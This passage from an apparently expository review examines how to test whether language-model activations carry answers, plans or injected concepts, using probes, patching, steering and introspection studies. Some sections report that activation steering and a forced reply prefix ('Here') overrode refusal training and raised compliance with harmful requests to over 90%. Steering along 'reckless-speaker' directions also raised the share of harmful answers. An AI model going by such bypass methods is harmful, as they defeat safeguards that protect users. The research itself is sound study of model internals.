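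Wang and Zhu also replaced 30% of the tokens in the 10% prefix with random ones, which lowered the success rate of the continuations by only 2.8 points. They take this to mean that the answer is deeply embedded in the model's state. Given the comparison with no prefix, a simpler explanation is that the model hardly needed the prefix and could solve the problem again from the question.

Their "commitment" therefore means only that the model will probably get the problem right from this point, not that it already has an answer or will keep one. In 29 problems, the 8-billion-parameter model reached the correct answer in its full reasoning and later replaced it with a wrong one.

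### Two targets at the same position

None of these methods checks whether a signal for the final answer is instead a signal for the next words. In the 397 example, a researcher could run the probe just before the "No" in "Is 397 divisible by 13? No." The final answer is "yes", so the probe is following the next word if it outputs "no" here, and isn't following it if it outputs "yes".

Han and colleagues used this idea to build a control they call emission-controlled dual-target probing. In their synthetic puzzles, each candidate answer appears once, in the same role and at a random place, so that its presentation doesn't reveal the solution. The models reasoned in writing before answering, and the main analysis uses only correct replies.

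For each reply, the position rule picks the token immediately before the first mention of a wrong candidate, provided that the reply has not yet named the right one. The researchers then fit two readers to the activations at that position. Each reader is a small probe that scores each candidate by comparing the activation with the model's representation of the candidate's name. One reader is trained to predict $M$, the candidate that the model names next, and the other to predict $F$, the final answer. The position rule guarantees that $M$ and $F$ differ.

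The targets have different chance levels. With $K$ candidates, a blind guess at $F$ is right $1/K$ of the time. But $M$ is always a wrong candidate, so a reader that had only learned to exclude the right one would guess among $K-1$ and be right $1/(K-1)$ of the time. Han and colleagues use this higher figure as the chance level for $M$, which makes the test stricter. The emission gap compares how far each accuracy exceeds its own chance level, averaged over puzzles with different $K$:

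$$\Delta_{\text{emit}} = \Big[\text{Acc}(M) - \mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac{1}{K-1}\big]\Big] - \Big[\text{Acc}(F) - \mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac{1}{K}\big]\Big].$$

On 353 puzzles, the reader recovered Qwen3.5-4B's next mention with an accuracy of .966, against .234 by chance, and the final answer with an accuracy of .221, against .186 by chance. The gap, which is the margin over chance for the next mention minus the margin for the final answer, was .696 when calculated from unrounded figures, with a 95% interval of .648 to .744. For Llama-3.1-8B, on 308 puzzles, the accuracies were .867 for the next mention, against .244 by chance, and .240 for the final answer, against .192 by chance, and the gap was .575.

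Even the small excess for the final answer may not show that the activations encode that answer. At these positions, the candidate about to appear is never the final answer, so a reader that identified this candidate could rule it out and guess among the others. It would be right about 23.4% of the time for Qwen and 24.4% for Llama, slightly more often than the actual readers were.

The main analysis uses layer 32, the last layer of Qwen3.5-4B, where the activation has to predict the next token. The result might therefore be special to that layer, so Han and colleagues repeated the test at four earlier ones:

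| Layer | Next mention | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | .204 | .173 |
| 20 | .906 | .212 |
| 24 | .946 | .196 |
| 28 | .966 | .204 |
| 32 | .966 | .221 |

At layer 16, the reader recovered neither target. From layer 20 onwards, it recovered the next mention almost perfectly but the final answer barely better than chance, so the result is not confined to the last layer.

The researchers also tested how accurately the reader identified the final answer around its first appearance in the conclusion. Accuracy was .182 sixteen tokens before, .393 four tokens before and .857 one token before, then fell to .389 two tokens after. A study that tested only the last token before the answer could report that the model "knows" its answer, even though the same reader is much less accurate a few words earlier.

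The result is less certain outside these puzzles. On a set of logical deduction problems, only 61 replies met the position rule, too few for the planned analysis. A looser rule that also allowed positions after the right candidate had appeared admitted 379 replies, with accuracies of .705 for the next mention and .166 for the final answer.

The method needs at least three candidates. With two, the chance level for $M$ is $1/(2-1) = 1$, because the next mention is never the final answer and so must be the other candidate. The two targets would then contain the same information, and reversing the output of a reader for one would give a reader for the other. For a yes-or-no question such as the one about 397, the researcher would have to vary the next word and the final answer independently, using positions before "yes" and before "no" in replies that end each way.

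### The opposite order on MMLU

Han and colleagues then found the reverse. They fixed the rules for a further test in advance and ran it on Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, with 467 MMLU questions. The test differed from the one on puzzles in nearly every respect:

| | Puzzles | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Requested as part of the reply | The model's own thinking mode |
| Replies | Correct only | Correct and incorrect |
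| Positions | Just before the first wrong candidate | All positions where the next letter differs from the final one |
| Next mention | Starts at the next token | First option letter within 64 tokens |
| Activations the reader receives | One position | All positions so far |

Here the reader predicted the final answer better than the next mention. At layer 22, its accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the most common letter by .628 for the final answer and by .230 for the next mention. The difference was .398 (97.5% interval .336 to .459), and it was almost the same at layer 31.

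Further analyses, which the team had not planned, make it unlikely that the reader was only copying letters from the text. At positions before the reasoning had mentioned any option letter, the reader's accuracy for the final answer was still .402 above the baseline. Repeating the most recently mentioned letter would have been only .175 above it. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the reader gave the model's answer .798 of the time and the correct answer .115 of the time.

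The strengths of the two signals are hard to compare because the final answer stays the same throughout a reply while the next mention keeps changing. A predictor limited to one letter per question could score at most .577 on the next mention but could be perfect on the final answer. When each result was scaled by the room for improvement above its baseline, the final answer still scored higher, at .868 compared with .324 for the next mention.

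Han and colleagues state that they cannot identify what reversed the order, because the model, task, positions and reader all changed together. They tried to separate the effects of model and task by running two models on both tasks with one method, but the probes for the next mention did not train reliably on the puzzles. An exploratory run of Qwen3.5-4B on MMLU did work at layer 19, and there too the final answer was the stronger signal, by .356. The same model had shown the opposite order on the puzzles, so if the exploratory result holds up, a difference between the two models cannot fully explain the reversal.

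The task plausibly explains this. Llama solved the puzzles at the chance rate of .178 without written reasoning and at .511 with it. If a model can't find the answer until it has worked through a puzzle, there is no early decision to detect. Many MMLU questions only require recall, and Boppana and colleagues also detected the final answer from the start on these.

A reader's result also depends on how many positions it receives. In Boppana and colleagues' study, a probe given the activation at a single position predicted DeepSeek-R1's final letter 32% of the time, while the attention probe, given all positions, did so 88% of the time. The answer was evidently easy to read at some positions but not at most. Han and colleagues' reader for the puzzles received only one position, so it could have missed an answer that the model had represented elsewhere and could still access through attention.

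An incomplete replication is consistent with this. Han and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, that Boppana and colleagues had also tested on MMLU-Redux. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, a reader limited to the latest 64 tokens recovered the final letter 29.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for always guessing the most common letter. Boppana and colleagues' probe, which received the whole prefix, averaged 64% over all positions in the same model. The two figures cover different samples and positions in the reasoning, but the 64-token window may have cut off the part of the text where the answer was readable.

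### What an early decision would have to look like

The puzzle result undermines the common inference that a model has settled on an answer if a researcher can read that answer from its activations at some position. The activations may instead reflect a candidate that the model is about to mention and reject. This problem applies most directly to probes that receive a single activation near the name of an option. It is less of a threat to Boppana and colleagues' findings at the start of the reasoning, where the final letter may be hundreds of tokens away.

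In the puzzles, one small reader, applied at selected positions, found the next mention but almost no information about the final answer. The reader could detect an artificial answer signal added at a tenth of full strength (a later section explains this check). The result still doesn't rule out early decisions, because a model might represent its answer in a form that this reader cannot use. The MMLU results are evidence that information about the final answer can be present before any option letter appears, and Han and colleagues say that both sets of findings can be true.

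The MMLU results still don't show when the model settled on its answer. They have no text-only baseline, and a strong text reader could predict many of the model's correct answers from the question alone. Wrong answers are more informative, because a knowledgeable reader would tend to predict the right letter. But the figure of .798 for wrong answers covers the whole reasoning, including positions where the model had already written its choice. A sharper test would use only questions that the model gets wrong and only positions before the reasoning favours any option. It would also give the same prefix to a text reader trained on the model's past answers. If the probe still predicted the model's wrong answer more often than that reader did, the claim that the activations reveal the answer early would be much stronger.

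A probe can also predict an answer that isn't yet settled, because the model tends to reach certain answers from certain kinds of question. One way to test whether the answer is settled is to let the model continue many times from the same point, as Wang and Zhu did, but count how often it gives its own original answer rather than the correct one. The researcher would then repeat the test from the bare question. If 90% of continuations from the halfway point give the original answer and 60% from the question do, the first half of the reasoning has narrowed the outcome. If both figures are 90%, the question had already nearly fixed the outcome, although the model may still have to reason its way to the answer each time.

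The researcher also has to limit how much the model can reason before answering, to distinguish an answer it already has from one it will reliably work out. Forced answers do this, but their accuracy depends on the wording used to force them, so the test needs several wordings and a comparison with forced answers to the bare question. If the probe, most of the wordings and nearly all of the continuations agree on an early answer, it would be a reasonable candidate for a settled one. Their agreement would not show that the later reply depends on the activations the probe reads. Experiments that steer answers before any reasoning begins test this directly by changing those activations.

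## Changing the internal state while the text stays the same

In ordinary runs of one model, the text determines the signal that a probe reads and also influences what the model writes next. The signal and the later answer can therefore agree even if the answer depends on some other part of the activations. Comparing 397 with 391 can't rule this out, because the text changes along with the signal. To test whether the model uses the signal, researchers have to change an activation while keeping the text the same.

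### Patching and steering

In the patching example from the first section, the researcher takes an activation from a source run on 391 and inserts it at the matching point of a run on 397. The new activation affects the higher layers at that position and, through attention, later positions. All earlier positions, and the lower layers at the patched position, keep what the model computed from 397.

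Steering adds a vector $v$ to the activation with a chosen strength $\alpha$:

$$\tilde h_t = h_t + \alpha v.$$

The vector is often the difference between two averages, such as the average activation before "yes" answers minus the average before "no" answers. Researchers can add it at one position or at every token the model writes.

With either method, the text stays the same only until the model picks a different token. From then on the two runs have different prefixes, and any further effect may come from the new words. Researchers can avoid this by measuring only the probabilities of the next token, or by teacher-forcing the same continuation in both runs.

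A large change to an activation can also alter an answer just by disrupting the model. Four controls help with this:

- A random vector of equal size tests whether any disturbance of that size has the same effect.
- A zero vector in place of the activation tests whether losing the original content is enough.
- An activation from an unrelated sentence tests whether any foreign state will do.
- A text condition supplies the same content in words, such as "A colleague has confirmed that this number is not prime." It shows what the content does when it reaches the model in the usual way.

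The random vector is the weakest of these controls. In a space with thousands of dimensions, it is nearly perpendicular to most directions the model uses, so it may have little effect on later layers. A vector for a different concept, like the one Lindsey used in his test with the word "bread", is a stricter control.

### Steering answers before any reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for answers that models form before they reason. Five chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters answered yes-or-no questions about anachronisms, logical deductions, socially acceptable behaviour and the plausibility of statements about sport. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and a probe read the activation at the colon. The team shuffled which option letter stood for "yes", so the probe could not succeed by predicting a letter.

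The probe's AUC for the final answer was at least 0.988 in every model for anachronisms and social behaviour, 0.808 to 0.961 for sport, and 0.688 to 0.878 for logical deduction, the task where written reasoning generally helped most. Answers could still change even when the AUC was high. When the researchers replaced a model's reasoning about anachronisms with a misleading version, 52% to 78% of its answers changed.

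They then took questions that a model had answered correctly and steered it towards the opposite answer at every token it wrote. For comparison, they steered with random vectors of the same size, perpendicular to the probe's direction. The probe's direction flipped more answers than the random vectors for every model and task. The gap was widest in the two largest models, mainly because random vectors affected them less.

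At high strengths, though, the random vectors flipped about half the answers, which is what guessing would produce on a yes-or-no question. A binary answer is therefore a poor outcome measure for this kind of test, because steering that only reduces the model to guessing will appear to control half its answers.

In one steered reply, the model stated that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then drew the steered conclusion from it. Cox and colleagues argue that inventing a suitable premise takes intact reasoning, so the flips are not just a breakdown. But of the 200 steered replies with wrong answers that they rechecked, only 47 had false premises and a conclusion that followed from them, according to the original labels, which a language model assigned. Another 40 had true premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, and 108 had both faults, which looks more like a breakdown.

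Cox and colleagues also caution that they steered the tokens of the final answer, so some of the effect may come from steering the choice of answer directly, without changing any earlier belief. Stopping the steering just before "The best answer is" would test this, but they leave that to future work. The invented premises show that steering affected the reasoning too, but once a false premise is in the text, the model may simply be following it.

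The probe read the activation at the colon, but the researchers steered only the tokens after it, so that activation never changed. Their experiment shows that the direction can change an answer, but not that the state before the reasoning normally does so. A more direct test would replace only the colon's activation with one from a question that has the opposite answer.

### Moving a rhyme from one couplet to another

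In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had models complete couplets that began with lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," or the same line ending in "fear". They replaced an activation in the "fright" run with the matching one from the "fear" run, then counted how often the model's next line rhymed with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear." Disruption alone might stop a model from rhyming, but it would seldom produce a rhyme with "fear".

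They patched two positions, the last word of the first line and the newline token after it. In the largest model of each of three families, probes at the newline predicted the coming rhyme clearly better than probes at the first word of the second line. The table shows how often the new rhyme appeared when the researchers replaced the activations at every layer of one position, with 100 completions per cell from five pairs of lines:

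| Model | Last word patched | Newline patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

The signal at the newline was readable in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but changing it hardly affected the rhyme. Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma 3 27B used this signal to rhyme. When that model was patched one layer at a time, patches to the last word worked in the early layers but lost most of their effect around layer 30, as patches to the newline became effective, reaching 63% at layer 33 (95% interval 48% to 78%).

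Ma and Rui ran two of the controls described above at the last word, replacing its activation with zeros or with the activation from the same position in a sentence about warm weather and singing birds. Neither control produced the new rhyme more than occasionally at any layer. The actual patches, which used the "fright" and "fear" lines, produced it up to 96% of the time in Gemma 3 27B and up to 90% in Qwen3-32B.

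The tests at the newline, which bear on the more interesting claim, lack these baselines. The choice of outcome partly makes up for this, because a general disturbance would not favour words that rhyme with "fear". The researchers also traced the effect to five attention heads, which are units within a layer that each draw on earlier positions differently. When they changed only what these heads carried from the last word to the newline, the new rhyme appeared 57% of the time. The same change to randomly chosen heads produced it 0% of the time, but those heads may carry little from the last word, so the newline may have changed less.

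The measure shows that the newline in Gemma 3 27B influences how the next line will end. Because it counts any word with the right sound, it doesn't show that the model has already chosen a particular word.

### Adding and removing a persona

Damage to the model is also unlikely to explain the results of Nadaf's steering with the reckless-speaker directions, which he had extracted from identical replies after opposed instructions. An answer counted as harmful only if the judge also found it coherent. The share of harmful answers rose with each increase in steering strength, from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and then the 45.4% given in the first section, while at least 98% of responses remained coherent. The share stayed flat under the random control, which is fairly good evidence that the size of the added vector alone doesn't explain the rise. But Nadaf used a single random draw and one model,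 so the control doesn't show how much the effects of random vectors vary.

Adding the directions shows that they can produce harmful answers, but not that a model's harmful answers depend on them when nothing is added. To test this, Nadaf took a model already fine-tuned on bad advice and removed the part of its activations along these directions while it wrote. Harmful answers fell by 36.0% (95% interval 16.6% to 51.9%), whereas removing random directions raised them by 1.6%. About a third of the behaviour therefore seems to depend on the directions. The rest may depend on other parts of the activations, or the removal may have been too weak to stop it.

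The random control is less well matched for removal than for addition. Two added vectors can have the same length, but activations may have only a small component along random directions, so removing those directions may change the activations less than removing the tested ones. Nadaf acknowledges this limitation of a related experiment, in which he removed the directions throughout fine-tuning. A fairer control would remove other directions that account for as much of the activation as the tested ones.

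### Asking models about an injected concept

In these experiments the model's own words can change once the steering takes effect. *Latent Introspection* avoided this by fixing every word up to the measurement. The researchers added a vector for a concept, such as love or programming, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed a first message and a preset reply. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The answer began with the preset words "The answer is", and they measured the probability of "yes" as the next token.

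The injection raised that probability from 0.8% to 39.9% when the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states. Without the document, it rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect. Injection also had almost no effect on factual questions with obvious answers, but it raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Under several prompts, that probability changed more on these questions than on the one about injection, so part of the effect may be a general change in how the model answers when it is unsure.

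The researchers also asked the model which of nine concepts they had injected, giving it the options as a numbered list in shuffled order. They took the answer from layer 62 of 64 by applying the model's final output step there, because the signal weakens in the last layers. With the explanatory document, the answers contained 1.05 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17. The best of 24 prompts gave 1.66 bits.

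The results varied by concept. With the document, the readout named "programming" 99.7% of the time when that concept was injected, but it also named "programming" 43% of the time on average across all nine injected concepts. It almost never named "cats" or "bread". Still, its answers carried more information about the injected concept than noise alone could produce, so the later computation depends on what the researchers injected.

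That result supports the claim that the model uses its internal state, since the words were identical with and without the injection. It is weaker evidence that the model recognises a change to that state, because the injected concept may simply persist in the activations and make its number on the list more likely. The researchers acknowledge this limit.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* includes the missing text condition. In some trials, the researchers injected a concept into the model's activations. In others, they left the activations alone and told the model, "You are obsessed with X. Everything you want to say somehow relates to X." When the models had to choose between an injected thought and no intervention, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B detected many injections with few false alarms on ordinary trials, but they often called the text condition an injection too.

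Adding an option for textual manipulation did not solve the problem. Llama scored near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Yet a model could have identified the textual-manipulation trials by reading the instruction in the prompt. *Latent Introspection* hints at a similar problem, since telling the model, wrongly, that researchers had fine-tuned its weights worked about as well as describing the injection correctly.

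The two studies are compatible because they test different claims. An altered activation can change a model's answer, and the change can depend on the injected concept, even if the model can't tell an altered state from altered input. *Can LLMs Introspect?* gives the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule would detect many injections, and the activations would cause its reports, but nobody would say that it monitors its own state.

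### States that no prompt could produce

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any prompt could produce. This objection applies to all the steering results above.

A model with a limited context accepts a finite number of prompts, and each prompt gives one activation at a chosen layer and position. The activations that prompts can produce are therefore isolated points in a continuous space. A prompt could produce a steered activation only if adding the steering vector to one of these points gave exactly another of them.

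To prove that this doesn't happen, take a steered activation $\tilde h$ from one prompt and an ordinary activation $h'$ from another, and consider the squared distance between them as a function of the model's weights $\Theta$:

$$g(\Theta) = \lVert h'(\Theta) - \tilde h(\Theta) \rVert^2.$$

For common designs, this function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only for choices of weights that together have probability zero. The authors rule out the first case by constructing one choice of weights for which the distance isn't zero. The steering vector may depend on the weights, so the proof covers vectors computed as a difference of averages. The result holds with probability one for randomly initialized weights, and ordinary training preserves it.

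The team also tested three models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. A search through the whole vocabulary recovered the original prompts from untouched activations, but it found no match for steered ones, even at the first token. They then tried to imitate steering with text by showing a model up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. With 32 or more, the model often stopped refusing, as it did when steered, but its activations were further from the steered ones than they were without any examples.

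The theorem alone gives little information about how abnormal a steered state is. It would apply even to a change of one part in a billion, and rounding shifts activations by more than that in every run. A new prompt also produces an activation that the model has never computed. Mishra and colleagues prove only that steered states don't exactly match ordinary ones, and leave open how close they come. For the use claim, that distance matters more than the lack of an exact match.

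In some experiments that distance is large. Cox and colleagues define their vector so that a strength of 1 would move the average "no" activation at the colon to the average "yes" activation, and they tested strengths from 2 to 20. Ma and Rui repeated their rhyme experiment with a steering strength of 1.5, which is much closer to the natural difference. Again, only Gemma 3 27B among the three largest models responded at the newline.

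A steering result supports the claim that changing the signal can change behaviour. It does not establish that the differences text normally produces in the signal also change behaviour, because later layers might respond to a direction only when it is far stronger than any text makes it.

Mishra and colleagues show that steering can change a model's behavior even when a forced prefix does not. Forcing Llama 3 8B to begin its reply with "Here" raised its rate of compliance with harmful requests from 4% to 93%, and steering raised it to 99%. In a version trained to resist attacks on its activations, compliance stayed at 0% with the forced word but rose to 91% with steering.

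Researchers can more safely infer how the model normally works from a steering experiment if they keep the steering strength within the natural range. It also helps to check that the signal's ordinary variation across prompts goes with changes in behaviour about as large as those steering produces.

Patching from a natural run is less exposed to the objection, because the inserted activation comes from real text and has an ordinary size and direction. But its combination with the surrounding activations can still be unnatural. After Ma and Rui's patch, the newline had an activation from a line ending in "fear", while the word before it still had activations from "fright". If different prompts always give different activations, as Nikolaou and colleagues found, no prompt could produce both. Swapping stored keys and values in the haggis experiment created a similar mismatch between request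 and reply. A patch avoids the problem entirely only if it replaces everything, which just reproduces the source run.

Ma and Rui acknowledge that the newline activation may influence the rhyme only when someone inserts it artificially. Some evidence against this is that changing the last word's activation above layer 30 no longer changed the rhyme. The information must already have reached later computation by another route, probably through the newline. Patching between lines that differ in a single word also keeps the mismatch between the inserted activation and the text small.

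### When an intervention fails

The claim that a model uses a signal is doubtful if changing the signal affects behaviour no more than an equally large change without the relevant content, provided that the same method works where it should. The rhyme experiment showed that the method works in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because patching the last word changed about three quarters of the rhymes. Patching the newline, with the same lines and procedure, changed almost none. The newline therefore doesn't determine the rhyme in those models. It could still play a smaller role, because the last word was intact and could have overridden it. Replacing the last word with a neutral one in both runs would show whether the newline can serve as a backup.

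A narrower claim can fail even when steering changes the answer. If the answers no longer flipped when Cox and colleagues stopped steering before the answer phrase, the direction would affect the choice of the final word, but there would be no evidence that it acts through the reasoning. If a text condition has the same effect as an injection, the use claim still holds, but the claim that the model's report is specifically about its internal state fails.

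A failed intervention is much weaker evidence without such a comparison. The researcher may have intervened at the wrong layer or too weakly, or the model may hold copies of the same information at other positions. The probe's direction may also predict the answer even though later layers don't use that direction.

Cox and colleagues faced this uncertainty with GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model. Their probe predicted its answers about anachronisms with an AUC above 0.9, but steering changed hardly any more answers than random vectors did. They suggest that the model relies more on its written reasoning than on an early answer, but concede that their steering method may be too weak for reasoning models.

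In Gemma 3 27B, the cause of one such failure is known. Ma and Rui replaced the output of one attention head at a time at the newline, and no single replacement measurably affected the rhyme. Replacing the three heads that attended most strongly to the last word did almost nothing, but replacing the top five together produced the new rhyme 46% of the time.

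## Deciding which results count against the claim

A researcher who replaced Gemma 3 27B's attention heads only one at a time could have wrongly concluded that none of them affected the rhyme. To avoid this, researchers need to decide before an experiment which results would count against the claim and which would only show that the experiment was too weak to test it.

### Verdicts for the four claims

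In the table, "minimum" means the smallest effect that would matter, which the researcher sets in advance.

| Claim | Control | Supports the claim | Counts against it | Decides nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond-text | Text-only baseline on the same prefix | Adding the activations to a named text reader improves its predictions by more than the minimum | The whole interval for the improvement lies below the minimum | A high probe score alone; a lead over a reader with less text; an interval that includes both zero and the minimum |
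| Context | Text-matched control | A named signal on identical tokens moves as predicted, and more than after irrelevant changes of context | It moves no more than after irrelevant changes or a replay, in a test able to detect the minimum | Some difference between the activations; a difference on texts whose tokens don't match |
| Persistence | Forced prefix | After opposing text, the reading still depends on the model's own answer, and neither the questions nor a poor fit explains this | The reading follows the forced text, and any remaining own-answer effect is below the minimum | Agreement in ordinary transcripts; supporting prefixes; a probe that no longer works on forced text |
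| Use | Patching or steering with the text fixed | Changing the signal shifts behaviour as predicted, and more than an equally large change without the relevant content | It has no such effect, although the same method works where it should | High probe accuracy; a failed intervention with no working comparison; answers that fall to guessing |

Suppose the beyond-text claim requires an improvement of at least 0.02 bits. An interval from 0.03 to 0.07 supports the claim, one from −0.01 to 0.01 counts against it, and one from −0.01 to 0.05 is inconclusive. If the interval runs from 0.005 to 0.015, the claim fails because the gain from the activations, though statistically reliable, is too small to matter.

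A result can support only part of a claim. Suppose the reckless-speaker signal on a fixed set of words rises by 2 points when the instruction describes the speaker as reckless, and by 1.5 points when it describes a previous writer as reckless. This supports the claim that the signal depends on context, because the words are the same and only the instruction changes. But only the 0.5-point difference between the two increases can support the more specific claim that the signal represents the speaker, and that difference needs its own confidence interval.

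Mixed outcomes are most common for persistence. In the invented example with a prefix effect of 3 and an own-answer effect of 1, the probe does not keep predicting the model's own answer, but the weaker claim that some trace of that answer remains can still be true. Researchers can describe cases in between with a ratio:

$$R = \frac{\text{own-answer gap after forced statements}}{\text{own-answer gap after neutral text}}.$$

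$R$ is 1 if the forced statements displaced none of the signal and 0 if they displaced all of it. For the earlier gaps of 3 and 1, $R$ is one third. That average could mean that every question keeps a third of its signal, or that a third of the questions keep all of it and the rest keep none. Plotting how far the reading moves on each question would distinguish these cases, and the model's later answers would show whether its answers also changed on the questions where the signal flipped.

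The use claim can also hold in part. For example, removing the reckless-speaker directions prevented only about a third of a fine-tuned model's harmful answers. An intervention with no effect is harder to judge. Han and colleagues steered Qwen3.5-4B towards a different candidate at the point where it states its answer. Steering should have worked most easily there, but none of 400 answers changed. Following a rule they had set beforehand, they called the experiment uninterpretable rather than reporting that the signal has no effect.

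The team then replaced a whole activation just before one candidate's name with an activation from just before another's. The model named the second candidate in 70% of cases, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. The team had set no minimum effect for this exploratory test, so they did not conclude that the final answer is independent of the swapped activation. The change in the next name is also roughly what one would expect, because an activation just before a name has to help produce it.

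### Why a small excess is not zero

Before the first mention of a wrong candidate, Han and colleagues' reader identified the final answer with an accuracy of .221, against .186 by chance, in 353 replies. The excess did not reach their threshold of three standard errors, but this doesn't mean that it is zero. An approximate 95% interval is

$$(.221 - .186) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{.221 \times .779}{353}} = .035 \pm .043,$$

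or from −.008 to .078. The data are consistent with a reader that has no information about the answer, and also with one that is right about 1.4 times as often as chance.

The threshold was strict. Accuracy had to exceed chance by .062 to pass, so a reader with a true excess of .05 would have passed only about 30% of the time. The observed excess was 1.70 standard errors, which would have been just significant in a conventional one-sided test at the 5% level. Han and colleagues describe their threshold as a screening rule, not a test of whether the signal is absent.

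The team also tested a larger sample from the same puzzles, using the first wrong candidate in every reply, including replies where the right candidate had already appeared. Across these 883 replies, accuracy was .232, against .187 by chance, and the excess of .045 passed the threshold. This excess differs from the smaller sample's by only .010, so the results don't show that the signal appears only once the model has named the answer. As the team acknowledge, the smaller sample may have been too small to detect the same weak signal.

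To show that a signal is negligible, researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, the largest excess they would treat as practically zero. The usual version uses two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which means the 90% interval must lie entirely within the margin on both sides of zero. The 90% interval here is −.001 to .071, so the result fails with a margin of .05. It would pass with a margin of .10, but researchers would have to choose that margin before seeing the interval, since any result passes if the margin is wide enough.

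The sample needed for the equivalence test depends on the true excess. With a margin of .05, an 80% chance of passing requires about 520 replies if the true excess is zero and about 4,700 if it is .035. If the true excess is .035 and the margin is .03, no sample would be large enough, because the excess lies outside the margin. Passing the test would show equivalence only for this reader at these positions. These intervals also leave out variation between training runs of the reader.

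### Planted signals and probes that do not train

A low score is more informative if the same probe can detect a signal that researchers know is there. In a planted-signal test, they add a known signal to the activations, train the probe again and check whether it succeeds. Han and colleagues added the model's representation of the right candidate to each activation, at full strength, one tenth and about one thirtieth:

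| Model | Full strength | One tenth | About one thirtieth | Nothing added | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | .975 | .317 | .249 | .221 | .186 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | .867 | .289 | .217 | .240 | .192 |

The reader can therefore detect answers in this form. Any natural signal of the same kind is probably weaker than one tenth of the planted one. The finer comparison, between .249 and .221, is less reliable because the difference is only about ten replies out of 353. The test covers only one way of encoding an answer, so the reader could still miss a strong signal along another direction.

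Researchers also need to recheck the reader's sensitivity for each task. On the logical deduction problems, the reader recovered the full-strength planted signal with an accuracy of .879 but scored only .177 at one-tenth strength, against .173 by chance, so a low score on natural activations there is much weaker evidence that the signal is absent. On MMLU, a first planted-signal test failed because the answer options were too similar in meaning, and Han and colleagues treated it as uninformative. After they changed how they represented the options, the reader recovered a one-tenth-strength signal with an accuracy of .882. They then tested the natural activations at the end of the prompt, where accuracy was .266 against .250 by chance. They had planned to call such a result "No Early Belief" but renamed it "Final-Answer Signal Not Detected", which the test can support.

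A probe can also fail because its training fails. When the team tried their MMLU method on the puzzles, training loss fell for only 2 of 12 probes for Qwen3.5-4B's next mention in a preliminary check, and they stopped there. For Qwen3-8B, one training run at each of the two layers ended with a higher loss than it started with. The final losses for the next mention were 1.80 to 1.91, while uniform guessing on similar puzzles gives a loss of 1.79. The team did not compute accuracies for either model.

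If they had done so, the accuracies might well have been near chance, and someone could have reported that the activations contain no information about the next mention. But a different reader had recovered Qwen3.5-4B's next mention almost perfectly on the same kind of puzzle. The comparison isn't exact, because the two experiments used replies from different modes of the model, but it shows how misleading that conclusion could have been. Before interpreting a low score, researchers should at least check that the training loss fell and that the probe does better than guessing on its own training examples.

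### When the wording of a question decides the result

Activation oracles, which answer questions about another model's activations, need a similar check for each question. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 replies. Jo then used an oracle to look for that recommendation in activations from before the model wrote it.

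First came a positive control, a case in which the right result is known. Jo gave the oracle activations from the words in which the model recommended walking. Keeping the activations fixed and changing only the question to the oracle produced these results:

| Question to the oracle | Correct |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 of 16 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 of 16 |
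| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 of 16 |

From the first question alone, Jo might have concluded that the activations held no trace of a recommendation that was already in the text. So a negative answer from an oracle is hard to interpret unless the same question wording has passed a positive control.

A positive answer also needs a baseline, because an oracle given two options may pick one whatever the activations contain. On activations from unrelated prompts, the oracle chose "walk" in only 4 of 23 clear answers, so a habit of choosing it cannot explain the 11 correct answers. On activations from just before the recommendation, it chose "walk" for 10 of the 16 replies that went on to recommend walking, but also for 5 of the 6 that went on to recommend driving. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that longer reasoning sometimes overrides it. The oracle may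 instead be responding to talk of a short trip, which was absent from the unrelated prompts about subjects such as philosophy and recipes.

### Shuffled labels

A high score needs controls as well, because a flexible probe may learn the labels without relying on the property they describe. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a test for this. In a task about parts of speech, they gave each distinct word a random label and used it every time the word occurred. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising which word has which label. The difference between its accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones is its selectivity:

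$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}.$$

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that a probe could label "walk" as a verb by memorising the word, without using its role in the sentence. Testing on new sentences would not reveal this, because "walk" appears in those too. Hewitt and Liang found that simple probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy on the real task.

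Pimentel and colleagues object that a lookup table solves this control task as well as anything can, whereas in real language a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. The control may therefore be much easier than the task it is meant to match. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the random labels dropped substantially when the probes received activations from an untrained model. The control score thus depends on the activations as well as the probe, and low selectivity may partly reflect activations that make words easy to identify.

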